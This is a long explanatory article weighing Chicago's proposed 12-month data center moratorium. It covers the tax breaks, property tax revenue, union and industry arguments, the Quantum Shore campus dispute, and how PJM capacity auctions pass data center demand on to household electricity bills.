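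Which projects a pause stops also depends on the stage of approval it blocks. The Memphis proposal would stop the city from issuing building permits or site plans for new data centers, according to Hardiman, in *Council committee passes data center pause*. A developer there with an approved site plan but no building permit would have to wait, but could continue if the pause blocked only new applications.

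Sugar Grove, a village near Aurora, chose something close to Conway's approach. It was considering a moratorium in the spring, after Aurora adopted its rules, according to The Real Deal's *Sugar Grove weighs data center crackdown* (2026). The village president wanted a full pause, but some trustees feared that a ban would cause trouble over contracts. The village instead decided to require special approval for new data centers in the light-manufacturing district while staff rewrote the rules, according to Hoodline's *Sugar Grove Slams Brakes on Data Center Rush After Aurora Rule Shakeup* (2026).

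Chicago's council could use Conway's ordinance in the same way. It would end automatic approvals and give the task force time to work, and the council could still pass a moratorium later if applications piled up. In the meantime, though, members might approve a large project on conditions they had to improvise, and the city would live with it for decades.

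## The case that a pause costs Chicago money and jobs

Johnson and Conway both want to restrain data centers, though they disagree about how. The Data Center Coalition thinks the city should try to attract them. In the statement Kaufmann quotes, the group's Brad Tietz calls data centers "net revenue generators," meaning they bring governments more money than they cost, and says a moratorium would signal that Chicago "is closed for business."

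Chicago needs revenue to close the $882.4 million gap that Johnson's office projects in the city's 2027 budget. The gap is still large, though it is 23% smaller than the previous year's, according to WTTW's *Chicago Faces $882M Budget Gap in 2027* (2026). It is also well below the $1.16 billion that officials had once forecast for 2027, according to WTTW's *Chicago Faces $1.15B Budget Shortfall in 2026, $146M Gap in 2025*.

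Tietz also told Talamonti that Chicago will never be a significant hub for large-scale data centers, so he found it "a bit perplexing" that the city would pause them for a year. He means that a pause would scare off investors while protecting Chicago from very little, though by the same reasoning it would also cost the city little.

President Trump makes a much bigger claim. In a social media post that Kaufmann quotes, he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor," and promised those that accept them "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place."

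### The building trades and the state's tax breaks

The construction unions have fought hardest over state tax breaks. Since 2019, Illinois has exempted large data centers from sales taxes on equipment and building materials for up to 20 years. To qualify, a developer must invest at least $250 million, create at least 20 permanent jobs and sign a project labor agreement, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*. These agreements set pay and working conditions for a whole construction project, usually on union terms, so the tax break gives developers a strong reason to hire union workers.

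Governor JB Pritzker, who signed that law, proposed in February 2026 to stop granting new tax breaks for two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Looks to Halt Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Unions asked him to drop the idea. The Miami Herald reported that they and the tech companies then defeated it in the legislature, along with the POWER Act, a bill to regulate large data centers' use of water and energy. On June 5, Pritzker acted without the legislature, telling the commerce department to stop processing new agreements from July 1. Companies with existing agreements keep their tax breaks.

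The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the electricians' union, objected to Governor Pritzker's pause on data center tax break agreements. In a statement reprinted by Miller (2026) in *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*, the union argued that a governor can't suspend a program the legislature created just because lawmakers rejected his changes to it. Members of both chambers had written to Pritzker urging a pause and calling continued tax breaks "fiscally irresponsible," Capitol News Illinois reported. Their letter may help him politically, but it doesn't answer the union's legal objection, since a letter from some members can't suspend a law.

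Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, says the work will move, with developers building the same data centers in Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, on the same electrical grid, "just without Illinois workers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Ohio is a poor example because, according to the commerce department's report, the state's governor has also paused new tax exemptions for data centers. Indiana is a more serious worry because it is a short drive from Chicago.

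Pritzker has lost some goodwill over the dispute. The Illinois AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, said it planned to withhold endorsements for the November election while it looked more closely at who deserved them (Szalinski, 2026, *Here are the Illinois data centers on track for more than $650M*).

Pritzker's framework, published with the June order, would make data centers pay the grid costs they cause and disclose their water use. He backs cities that refuse data centers but says he lacks the authority to halt construction statewide. Doughterty (2026) reported in *Data center inaction* that talks in the legislature broke down again in the fall. A short session in January is the last chance to pass the POWER Act, according to Gopal (2026) in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*.

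The state's pause on its data center tax break complicates the industry's case against Johnson's proposed pause. A developer who starts planning a $250 million data center in Chicago today can't get the tax break, whether or not the city passes a moratorium. If that developer chooses Indiana instead, the city's pause may have had little influence on the decision.

Tietz applies the unions' argument to Chicago, saying that Johnson's moratorium would deprive union members of long-term construction work. But a city halt is much easier to avoid than a statewide one. A developer who can't build in the Loop may build in Elk Grove Village instead. Chicago would lose the building and its taxes, but many of the same electricians could do the work, because their union, Local 134, covers all of Cook County, including Elk Grove Village.

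### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers create a lot of work during construction and very little afterward. The Data Center Coalition (2023), in research with the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce, estimated that 13 projects in the state program had created more than 8,000 union construction jobs by May 2022, or about 615 per project. The companies behind the first 13 projects on the state's list promised a total of 299 permanent jobs, or 23 per project.

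The 8,000 figure comes from groups that want more data centers, and a count of construction jobs can include people who spend only a few months on a site. The permanent job figures are what data centers promised the state, and some may employ more people than that. But these problems are far too small to account for the gap between the construction and permanent figures.

The companies on the full list promise few permanent jobs. Through 2025, the state approved 34 projects with $10.7 billion in investment and 731 permanent jobs. For 29 of them, the company promised exactly 20 jobs, the legal minimum. One of these companies was HydraVault, which pledged to invest $270 million in the data center it is building on Chicago's Near South Side. For the five Chicago projects, companies promised 109 permanent jobs and $1.3 billion in investment.

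These are good jobs, which must pay at least 120% of the county average. But Trump's description of "jobs all over the place" is accurate only during construction.

### What the state gives up

The commerce department values the tax breaks for those 34 projects at $666.6 million, or about $912,000 per permanent job. That figure is a little unfair to the program because it leaves out construction work and property taxes.

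The $666.6 million is also a rough estimate. The department multiplies each company's promised investment by 6.25%, the state's sales tax rate. This overstates the cost where the investment includes wages or land, which sales tax doesn't cover. It may understate the cost over 20 years, since companies replace their servers every few years and can keep buying them tax-free. Szalinski points out that the department's previous report gave a higher total, $983.2 million, and that a possible error involving one data center in DeKalb accounts for much of the difference.

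The estimate also omits the tax revenue Chicago gives up on every data center project the state approves in the city. The Illinois General Assembly's *Data center investment* law exempts qualifying data centers from local sales taxes and from Chicago's own tax on goods bought elsewhere for use in the city.

The program also offers a tax credit worth 20% of construction wages in underserved areas. The state had issued no certificates for that credit by the end of 2025, though the electricians' union praised it, saying it supports working families.

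Whether the sales tax breaks cost the state anything depends on what the companies would have done without them. If a company would have gone elsewhere, Illinois would not have collected the tax anyway. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that opposes corporate subsidies, doubts that this happens often. She cites a 2018 study of dozens of tax incentives around the country, which estimated that the incentives made a decisive difference to profitability at only about a quarter of the facilities. Her comments appear in the Daily Herald's *Data centers near O'Hare win nearly $100M in local tax breaks*, an investigation by the Illinois Answers Project and the Chicago Tribune.

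### Property taxes near O'Hare

Property tax is the strongest part of the industry's case. The investigation found that 18 data centers in the northwest suburbs paid nearly $71 million in property taxes for 2025, an average of just under $4 million each. It puts state tax breaks at $278 million or more, which about four years of property taxes at that rate would match. But the state gives up the sales tax, while schools, villages and other local bodies collect the property tax every year, so a data center can be a good deal for Elk Grove Village even if it is a bad one for Illinois.

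Tietz's claim that data centers in Elk Grove Village yield four to six times as much property tax as "traditional properties" is hard to check, because he doesn't say which properties he means or whether he is comparing buildings or acres. For a rough comparison, the owners of a data center in nearby Northlake paid $617,000 a year when they were converting the building a decade ago and now pay more than $2 million, a little over three times as much. Some of that increase is probably inflation. But the building also has a county incentive, which normally cuts taxable value by 60% for the first ten years. If that full cut applies, the building would owe about $5 million without it, or eight times the old bill. Four to six times is believable for a data center that replaces a warehouse and pays full tax, but many don't pay full tax.

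Eleven of the 18 data centers had such incentives. Together with reductions won on appeal, these saved data center owners almost $100 million, more than all 18 paid. In Northlake, the average homeowner's bill would have been over $2,000 lower without the breaks, assuming the data centers had come anyway. Tietz answers that a town gets none of the revenue if it doesn't get the project.

Much of the argument is about which parts of a data center count as real estate. Illinois taxes real estate but not business equipment, so owners argue that generators and chillers are equipment. The county assessor says they are part of the property because a data center can't run without them. The resulting valuations can differ widely. Microsoft's appraiser valued its Northlake data center at nearly $250 million, and the assessor's office valued it at $873 million. The Board of Review, an elected body that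 hears appeals, settled on about $364 million.

Loudoun County, Virginia, is a misleading model for Chicago. *Fourth time's the charm* (Miller, 2024) reports that Alderperson Gilbert Villegas held it up as an example in 2024, when he predicted that data centers could one day bring Chicago $50 million to $100 million a year in property taxes. Loudoun gets about $800 million a year, but it taxes the equipment as well as the buildings. Chicago collects no property tax on equipment such as AI chips.

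### How a new building changes Chicago's budget

A new building doesn't automatically give an Illinois city more property tax revenue. Each local government sets a levy, the total amount it wants to raise from property tax, and the county divides that by the value of all taxable property to get the tax rate. If a data center opens and Chicago keeps its levy the same, the city collects the same amount as before, with the data center paying a share and everybody else paying slightly less.

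To get extra money, the city has to raise the levy. The Naperville Park District's *2026 Budget* explains that state law limits many local governments to annual increases of 5% or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower, but lets them collect more from new construction. That cap applies to Chicago's schools but not to the city government, because Illinois gives large cities broader taxing powers. The city's limits are mostly political. In 2024 the council unanimously rejected a $300 million property tax increase that Johnson wanted. A data center makes an increase easier to pass, because the city can collect the additional tax from the new building without raising anyone else's bill.

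The T5 Chicago II data center in Elk Grove Village shows roughly how much that share would be. Its developer pledged to invest $250 million, about as much as HydraVault. The Cook County Assessor’s Office's *Assessor’s Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (2026) puts its market value at $106 million, a figure that survived an appeal. If the same building stood in Chicago and had no tax breaks, the calculation would go like this:

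- Cook County assesses commercial property at 25% of market value, which gives $26.5 million.
- The state multiplies that by an equalization factor of about three, for a taxable value of about $80 million.
- Chicago's combined tax rate, covering the city, schools and other local governments, is around 7%, so the yearly bill would be about $5.6 million.
- The city government gets about a quarter of a typical bill, or $1.4 million. The schools get more than half.

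One data center could bring the city about $1.4 million a year if the council raised the levy to capture it. Chicago would need about 630 data centers to close the 2027 budget gap. A 60% incentive would cut the city's share to less than $600,000, and the taxes the site paid before must also be subtracted from the gain. In a tax increment financing district, growth in property taxes goes into a fund for local projects, so the money would not reach the general budget directly. Elk Grove Village has a district that collects this growth from more than half a dozen data centers.

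Supporters of Villegas's 2024 ordinance to encourage data storage in the city said a single data center could pay up to $13 million a year in property taxes, which looks high for Chicago. At the same tax rates, a building would need a market value of about $250 million to owe that much. Microsoft's Northlake data center would be worth enough, but a converted office building in the Loop probably wouldn't. Even from a building that valuable, the city government would get only about $3 million of the $13 million.

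Chicago would need nine to 18 data centers like T5's, all paying full tax, to meet Villegas's forecast. That is conceivable over a couple of decades, but the city has struggled to compete with its suburbs. In 2024 it had 29% of the metropolitan area's population but only 21% of its data center capacity. Land near O'Hare is cheaper, and developers were choosing it long before Johnson proposed a moratorium.

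Cities also collect permit fees, which reach the budget sooner than property taxes. Fees from data center construction helped Elk Grove Village cut its levy by 1.83% for taxes payable in 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *Elk Grove Village reduces property tax levy nearly 2%*. The owner of a $367,900 home saved $14.63. Elk Grove Village now has 20 data centers and a tiny fraction of Chicago's population, so the "far lower taxes" that Trump promises homeowners from data centers should have shown up there. A $14.63 saving is weak support for that promise, although the village levy is only one part of a homeowner's bill.

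### What a 12-month halt could cost

The cost of a pause depends on which projects it would delay, and several of Chicago's are probably too far along to be delayed. HydraVault had its construction permit by October 2025 and expected its first users in December 2026, according to *HydraVault secures permit to build downtown Chicago AI data centre* (Pattanaik, 2025). The 33-megawatt conversion at 400 S. LaSalle St. was also due to open in late 2026, Morgan Lewis (2025) reported, though its third phase might still need permits.

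The plan for 300 W. Adams St. is the project a pause would most likely delay. The effect on Metro Edge's $257 million data center in the Illinois Medical District is less clear, because Baxtel's *Metro Edge* lists the project as both under construction and planned. A moratorium could apply to a later phase even if the first went ahead.

If the pause delayed three projects, each worth as much as T5's data center, it would hold up about $17 million a year in property taxes, of which the city government would get about $4 million. That is probably an overestimate, because 300 W. Adams would be a partial conversion and the other two would be single phases of larger projects. If the developers waited and then built, Chicago would lose roughly one year of that money. The $4 million is less than half of 1% of the 2027 gap, and hardly any of it would have arrived in 2027, because the buildings wouldn't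 be finished and Cook County collects property taxes a year late. The 2027 budget would mainly lose some permit fees, most of which would come in later.

At the industry's average number of jobs per project, delaying three projects by a year would also delay about 1,800 construction jobs and 60 permanent ones. An electrician counting on the work at 300 W. Adams would have a long wait, but the loss across the city is small, especially if builders are hiring near O'Hare.

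The cost to the city would rise to about $4 million a year if developers abandoned all three projects for good, minus any revenue from other uses of the sites. The hyperscale data center proposed for the quantum campus could add to that loss, unless the council exempted it. If that data center were worth as much as Microsoft's in Northlake and paid full tax, it would bring in about $19 million a year, including nearly $5 million for the city.

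A 12-month pause might also be extended. In November, the city council in Bloomington, Illinois, added two years to its moratorium on data centers using more than 5 megawatts, according to Seils (2026) in *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years*. That gives developers reason to wonder whether Chicago would end its pause on time.

That is the strongest version of Tietz's warning about signals, and nobody can reliably quantify it. But even if a bad reputation drove away nine future data centers the size of T5's, enough to reach the low end of Villegas's forecast, the city government would lose about $13 million a year, or about 1.4% of the gap Johnson has to close in 2027.

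## Residents who want more than a pause, and Johnson's own record

Many activists on Chicago's Southeast Side think a 12-month halt is too little. They live near the quantum campus and the site of the largest data center publicly proposed for the city. Johnson supports the campus, but some of the activists want him to stop it.

Katia Balba is a policy organizer with the Alliance of the Southeast, a community group. Inside Climate News reported that she called Johnson's August executive order a good start but also wanted a full moratorium and more concrete details on how the city would deal with pollution, power outages and utility costs. Johnson has since proposed the moratorium. His order left most of the details to his environment commissioner and a task force. The city may never have much to offer on utility costs because the state regulates electricity rates.

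Anthony Moser, who leads Neighbors for Environmental Justice on the Southwest Side, worries more about enforcement. In a 2023 report he argued that Chicago had failed to hold businesses to its environmental laws, and he wants to know what the city will do when a data center breaks the new rules. The yearly compliance checks in Johnson's order will help only if officials are willing to refuse a certificate to a building that many other businesses depend on.

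The Alliance of the Southeast has criticized the quantum campus since 2024, when its executive director, Amalia NietoGomez, objected to how fast the project was moving, according to The Quantum Insider's *Chicago Citizens Group Urges Officials to Slow Down Quantum Computing Development* (2024). The alliance and several other groups, including Southside Together, have pressed for a community benefits agreement, a binding contract in which a developer promises neighbors things like jobs, cleanup and protection from rising rents. Southside Together now wants Johnson to shut the project down.

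### What the campus is and who pays for it

The South Works steel mill once employed more than 20,000 people on the lakefront in South Chicago. It closed in the early 1990s and left lead and oil in the ground, according to Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities. The developer Related Midwest is now rebuilding the 440-acre site as Quantum Shore. The quantum campus takes up 128 acres of it.

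Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. PsiQuantum, a California company and the campus's main tenant, plans to build one large enough to be commercially useful. IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have also committed to the site. Some residents object to DARPA in particular because they fear quantum computers will make surveillance more powerful.

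Estimates put the whole development at $9 billion. It has received $850 million in Illinois tax support and $75 million from the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, according to Axios' *Neighbors split over $9B Quantum Shore project* (2026). WTTW News' *Officials Break Ground on Quantum Computing Campus* (2025) put the state's investment at $500 million, so the larger figure probably includes tax breaks. Chicago has committed $5 million and a tax rebate, City Bureau's *South Siders Reject Quantum Campus* (2026) reports. Together, the state and Blue Owl contributions equal about a tenth of the $9 billion.

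Southside Together wants Johnson to withdraw the $5 million, reverse the rebate, revoke the construction permits and block new ones. Withdrawing the $5 million would have little effect on a project this size. Revoking the permits could stop it, but the developer would almost certainly sue.

### Electricity and water

Harley Johnson, the campus's chief executive, wrote to the mayor on August 14 that the campus "is not a data center" and won't contain one. He said its quantum computers would use a closed-loop helium cooling system, and that he expected the campus to need about as much water as an average hospital. He also said quantum computers would need much less power than a data center because they solve problems in fewer steps.

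He may be right about the water, though this is a forecast from the project's own chief executive about a machine nobody has built yet. His claim about power is harder to accept. ComEd expects the campus to draw up to 350 megawatts, according to South Side Weekly, a local newspaper. That is about a third of what a giant AI data center might use, but seven times the maximum load of the data center planned for 300 W. Adams St. Some quantum computers also need conventional servers alongside them, so the two kinds of building differ less than the letter suggests.

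Renee Redmond, a Southside Together organizer, told the newspaper that a data center and a quantum center are "all the same." She is wrong about the technology, but the comparison is reasonable when it comes to electricity. If Johnson objects to data centers because they strain the grid, he needs another reason to welcome a campus that could draw more power than several downtown data centers combined.

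### The data center proposed in 2025

In 2025 Related Digital, the developer's data center business, announced plans for a data center that would use at least 1 gigawatt, enough to power roughly 800,000 homes. It wanted to build on the north end of Quantum Shore, outside the quantum campus. WTTW News described the data center as part of the campus, but Axios' *Chicago mayor spars with activists on quantum* (2026) found that nobody had proposed one for the campus itself.

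This distinction caused a lot of confusion in August. Southside Together announced that the developers had "now committed" to keeping a data center off the campus, and credited Johnson's executive order. But the developers had given up nothing, because the letter covered only the 128 acres where they had never planned a data center. Related Midwest said it was focused on the first phase of the development and that a data center wasn't part of that phase. Neither Related company would tell reporters whether the data center might come later.

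Related Digital hasn't publicly canceled the project, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing it at the moment. City officials said in August that they had no license applications for a data center there.

Johnson's moratorium would cover the data center unless the council exempted the site. The moratorium might still make no difference, because Related could easily work on the quantum campus for those 12 months and apply for the data center afterward. Johnson told residents that any data center there would be "strictly bound" by his executive order, but a moratorium would end the order's wider review. If no permanent rules replace that review, Related could face a weaker one in 2028 than it would today.

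The moratorium probably wouldn't apply to the quantum campus. PsiQuantum's research facility will have 80,700 square feet, so it would need more than about 16,000 square feet of servers to exceed the ordinance's 20% threshold. The city would also have to decide whether a quantum computer counts as a server. Construction has started, which would give the developer a strong claim to finish. A pause meant to protect Chicago's electricity supply could therefore stop a 50-megawatt project in the Loop but not the 350-megawatt quantum campus.

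### "What I want is development"

Johnson met his critics on August 15, four days after he signed the order, at a Southside Together town hall in a school near the site. Lia Terrell, a group member, asked him whether the quantum campus fit his values. He answered that his values hadn't changed, that the state would see to the cleanup, and that he would do "what is legally possible" to keep development from hurting working people. He didn't agree to stop the project, and the audience booed as he left. Frederick Boyd, a resident with asthma, told The Chicago Reporter (2026) that the mayor "beat around the bush."

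Johnson was more direct in an interview a few weeks later. According to Mack's *Mayor Brandon Johnson Answers YOUR Tough Questions*, Johnson defended the campus by pointing to how little anyone has built on that part of the Southeast Side in the decades since the mills shut down. Asked whether he would want a quantum campus in his own neighborhood, he said, "What I want is development," and added that state lawmakers would have to help make sure it didn't come at residents' expense.

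Some of his neighbors to the southeast agree with him. Roni Facen, a high school principal who co-founded Southeast Neighbors for Quantum, told Axios that residents had seen 17 versions of projects for the lakefront, none of which had materialized. Jorge Perez, a steelworker's son who owns a bakery near the site, says most of the people at the town hall were outside activists. Perez runs a nonprofit that may build housing with the developer, though he says he wouldn't profit from it. His coalition supports both the data center and the quantum campus.

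The opponents also want the land to be used, but they want the city and state to spend the money on grocery stores, pharmacies, hospitals and schools. They doubt that the jobs would go to people nearby. South Side Weekly puts the total at roughly 900 full-time jobs, many of them highly specialized, and only about a third of South Shore residents aged 25 and older have a college degree.

Science for the People Chicago, a group of researchers and graduate students, argued in a July report that flooding could wash toxic metals from the site's soil into Lake Michigan. The Illinois Environmental Protection Agency has approved the cleanup plan on the condition that the developer does more testing. Johnson's argument for development doesn't address this objection, because careless construction on a contaminated site can harm a neighborhood even if it badly needs investment.

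It is hard to know which side most residents are on. Southside Together collected enough signatures to ask voters in three precincts whether work on the campus should pause, but the Chicago Board of Elections removed the question from the March 2026 ballot. The board agreed with lawyers who said the question broke a state rule limiting such questions to one subject.

### The 2024 ordinance

Two years before Johnson called for a moratorium, the council passed an ordinance to bring more data centers to Chicago. Its sponsor was Gilbert Villegas, the 36th Ward alderperson who chairs the council's technology committee. He complained that state incentives had produced $3 billion in data center development and that less than 15% of it had come to the city. He wanted the property taxes and jobs, and thought Chicago could use its own spending on data storage to get them.

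His original draft, Chicago City Council's *Data Residency Requirements for City Data*, would have required companies that stored city data to keep it in the United States. It would also have given companies a bidding advantage of 6% for keeping the data in Illinois, or 8% for keeping it in Chicago. On a $10 million bid, 8% is worth $800,000, so a company storing the data in Chicago could beat a rival that bid $9.3 million to store it outside Illinois.

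Villegas delayed an early committee vote after receiving memos of concern from Johnson's office and from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, The Daily Line reported. In July 2024, Johnson's staff lobbied council members to vote no. The staff thanked Villegas for his amendments but told the committee they still had concerns, according to Miller.

Business groups also fought the ordinance, because they thought it would raise the city's costs and weaken its cybersecurity. One critic, Brad Tietz, wanted the city to attract data centers by making zoning and permits easier. He worked for the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce at the time and now speaks for the Data Center Coalition. Johnson's staff could have shared the business groups' concerns without objecting to the buildings, so their opposition to the ordinance shouldn't be read as early opposition to data centers.

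According to Miller, Villegas then made several changes, including smaller incentives for local storage, and said the administration was now "neutral." His committee approved the ordinance on September 11, with only Daniel La Spata opposed, and the full council passed it a week later (McDevitt, 2024, *Council approves data center ordinance, appointment of Burnett as zoning chair*). WTTW News reported that all but one alderperson voted for it in the full council. The three council members now sponsoring the moratorium with Johnson were all in office then, so at least two of them probably voted to encourage data centers.

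The final ordinance was meant to attract data centers, but it also included a study that wasn't in Villegas's draft. In response to environmental activists' concerns, the council required city departments to set up a working group to study the centers' environmental and energy impacts. Its report was due on December 1, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Chicago advances ordinance mandating data center impact study* (2024). The group published its recommendations in July 2026, more than seven months late, and they became the basis for Johnson's executive order cracking down on the industry.

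### Did Johnson change his mind to win votes?

Johnson's record on Quantum Shore is the best evidence that he did. In 2024 he called PsiQuantum's investment "a groundbreaking leap into the future," as quoted in UChicago News' *Startup to build massive quantum campus on Chicago’s South Side*. He spoke at the groundbreaking in September 2025, months after Related Digital announced a data center for the same site, and praised the jobs and "educational pathways" the investment would bring. If he was already worried about data centers, he had an obvious chance to say so in that speech.

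He had reasons to worry by then. Axios had reported that July that data centers were already raising electric bills in Illinois. In the same month as the groundbreaking, a city planner presented the working group's preliminary findings, including that few regulations existed and that generators and cooling had major local effects (Patton (2025), in *Sustainable Data Centers Working Group*). Johnson called for a moratorium 11 months later, after progressive candidates, including some he supported, had campaigned against data centers. WTTW News said he was "clearly taking a page" from them.

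Johnson can reply that the industry changed. The first public proposal for a 1-gigawatt data center in Chicago came a year after the council's 2024 vote, and that center would use 20 times as much power as the conversion at 300 W. Adams. The preliminary findings also help him, because they show that city staff saw a gap in the rules long before he launched a campaign. But the industry's growth was already public knowledge in 2024, when activists were worried enough to demand a study.

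Johnson also had less to reverse than the council did. His administration first opposed the 2024 ordinance and then stayed neutral, so he has moved from neutrality to a temporary halt, while most council members would have to move from active encouragement. At the town hall, he refused to turn against the quantum campus in front of people he has long counted as his base, which suggests he isn't only trying to please activists. He may believe in the project, or he may have decided that Governor Pritzker, the developer and the project's local supporters matter more.

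The change in the industry explains fairly well why Johnson wants stricter rules, but not why he waited until August 2026 to ask for a halt. The working group's lateness accounts for some of the delay, and the approaching election probably does too.

Johnson can defend his support for the quantum campus if he thinks that jobs and investment on the Southeast Side justify the electricity. But then he can't treat heavy electricity use as a sufficient reason to stop a building elsewhere. The 1-gigawatt data center would be even harder to defend. If Related asks the council to exempt Quantum Shore from the moratorium and Johnson agrees, he would be exempting the proposal that best fits his own description of the problem.

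## What data centers do to Chicago's bills, water and air

Data centers have raised electricity bills in Chicago, though most of these data centers are elsewhere in the region and many are unfinished. They raise bills mainly through the capacity price, which electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM, the operator of the regional grid, sets that price by auction for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

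### From a demand forecast to a ComEd bill

PJM first forecasts the highest demand for a future year, which runs from June to May. The forecast includes data centers that developers expect to open by then. PJM adds a safety margin, currently 20%, so that the region should run short of power no more than about one day in ten years. Power plant owners then offer their capacity, and PJM pays every plant it accepts the same price, even if an old plant asked for much less. When the offers fall short of PJM's target, the price rises.

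Forecast demand has grown much faster than the supply of power plants. PJM raised its peak demand forecast for the year starting in June 2027 by about 5,250 megawatts, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase, according to the power company NRG (2025). The latest auction, in July 2026, attracted only about 525 megawatts of new capacity and left PJM roughly 6,800 megawatts below its target, Utility Dive reported. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, but after a series of delays it now buys less than two years ahead, which leaves most developers too little time to build a plant in response to a high price.

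ComEd, Chicago's utility, buys all the capacity for its default customers through PJM's main auction (Illinois Power Agency, 2025) and passes the cost on without a markup (Citizens Utility Board, *CUB Q&A*, 2026). It includes the charge in the supply price for each kilowatt-hour, so most households never see it separately. That price was 10.399 cents in June 2026, about 50% more than two years earlier, and capacity typically makes up about a fifth of it.

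A household's cost is easy to estimate:

yearly cost = price per megawatt-day × the home's share of peak demand in megawatts × 365

At the price for the year that began in June 2026, the charge for a home that accounts for 1.5 kilowatts (0.0015 megawatts) of the peak is $329.17 × 0.0015 × 365, or about $180. That is $15 a month, $2.70 more than the year before. ComEd (2026) told customers to expect an increase of $2 to $3 a month from the same auction, so 1.5 kilowatts is a reasonable guess for an average home. A house with central air conditioning could easily account for twice as much.

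The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column draws on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost to the example home | Data centers' share of PJM's capacity costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $16 | no estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $148 | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $180 | 45% |
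| 2027 | $333.44 | $183 | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $178 | 38% |

PJM's capacity price in 2026 is about twice the price for the year starting in June 2018, which was $164.77. Consumer groups often compare it with the 2024 price instead, which makes it about 11 times as high, but the 2024 price was unusually low.

### How much of the price comes from data centers

The market monitor estimates what the auction would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of its forecast. Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the July 2026 auction, and for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion, or 46%, over the last four auctions. NRDC's *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns* gives the monitor's figure for the first of those auctions as $9.3 billion. Subtracting the figures for the other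 three auctions from the $29.4 billion leaves about $7.3 billion for the current year, or 45%. On that basis, data centers cost the example home about $80 this year, or nearly $7 a month.

Data centers' share has fallen since 2025, mainly because PJM now caps the price. Without the cap, the July auction would have cleared at nearly $555 per megawatt-day across the region and $777 in ComEd's territory, according to Utility Dive. The example home would then pay about $425 a year from June 2028 instead of $178. PJM agreed with the region's governors and federal regulators to cap prices for four auctions, the American Public Power Association reported. PJM has held three of them, so the cap could end after the next one. NRDC's estimate that the average household would pay $70 more a month assumed a higher cap from the summer of 2028, but the cap was not raised.

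Customers are also paying for data centers that may never open. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones that developers hadn't built yet, Utility Dive reported. Some of that demand now looks doubtful. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of extra capacity, but it may need as little as 630 because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

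Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put most of the blame on how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand, rather than on data centers. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, and spent six months reconstructing PJM's model. They estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their argument is plausible, because PJM changed how it credits power plants' capacity in the same auction in which the price first jumped. In *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blames both a surge in data center demand and supply chain problems.

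Bowring and SemiAnalysis could both be right because they ask different questions. Bowring asks what customers would have paid under PJM's rules without data centers, while SemiAnalysis asks what they would have paid with data centers but a better model. Their answers can include some of the same costs, since a flawed auction raises costs more when demand is growing fast.

Capacity is also only part of a bill. PJM's total wholesale costs for the first part of 2026 were $56.7 billion, up 46%, and data centers accounted for 9% of them (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*). Synapse Energy Economics (2025) modeled ComEd's territory and found that new data centers would raise average residential bills by 8.3% between 2025 and 2040. That increase is substantial, but much smaller than the capacity figures alone suggest.

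The sharp increases some Chicagoans saw in their June bills mostly had other causes. From January through May, a one-time credit from federal nuclear tax subsidies saved the average ComEd customer about $13 a month. It ran out just as people turned on their air conditioners. Another credit, which Illinois law provides when energy prices are high, was worth roughly a penny per kilowatt-hour in June. It ends in May 2027, so bills could rise again next summer even if the capacity price barely moves.

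### What a halt inside Chicago could change

A halt in Chicago would have almost no effect on the capacity price. PJM has already held the main auctions that set it through May 2029. If the council passed Johnson's 12-month moratorium to start in January 2027, it would end more than a year before it could affect bills.

The projects the pause would stop are also tiny next to the regional grid. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156,000 megawatts in 2026 to 183,000 by 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which New Jersey's state government published. Igor Gabal's conversion of 300 W. Adams St. would draw up to 50 megawatts, less than one five-hundredth of that growth. If he built in Elk Grove Village instead, the data center would draw from the same grid and the pause would save electricity customers nothing.

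Related Digital's proposed 1-gigawatt data center at Quantum Shore is a better test of what Chicago could achieve by refusing a project. If the July forecast had included it and the city had blocked it, PJM would still have been nearly 6 gigawatts short of its target, and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap.

That could change if the cap expires. Without the cap, July's auction would have set a much higher price in ComEd's territory than in the rest of the region, because power lines can bring only so much capacity into northern Illinois when supplies are tight. Local demand would then matter more. About 21 gigawatts of capacity in ComEd's territory cleared that auction, so a 1-gigawatt data center would add noticeably to demand. Even so, Synapse cites a ComEd statement that developers had 14 gigawatts of data centers waiting to connect to its system, nearly all of which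 Chicago has no power to refuse.

The best argument that a city halt could lower bills is that other communities are opposing data centers too. In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns around the country led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). If enough communities in PJM's region refuse data centers, forecast demand will fall and the price should eventually follow. Chicago's halt alone would have too small an effect to notice on a bill, but so would a refusal by nearly any other single community.

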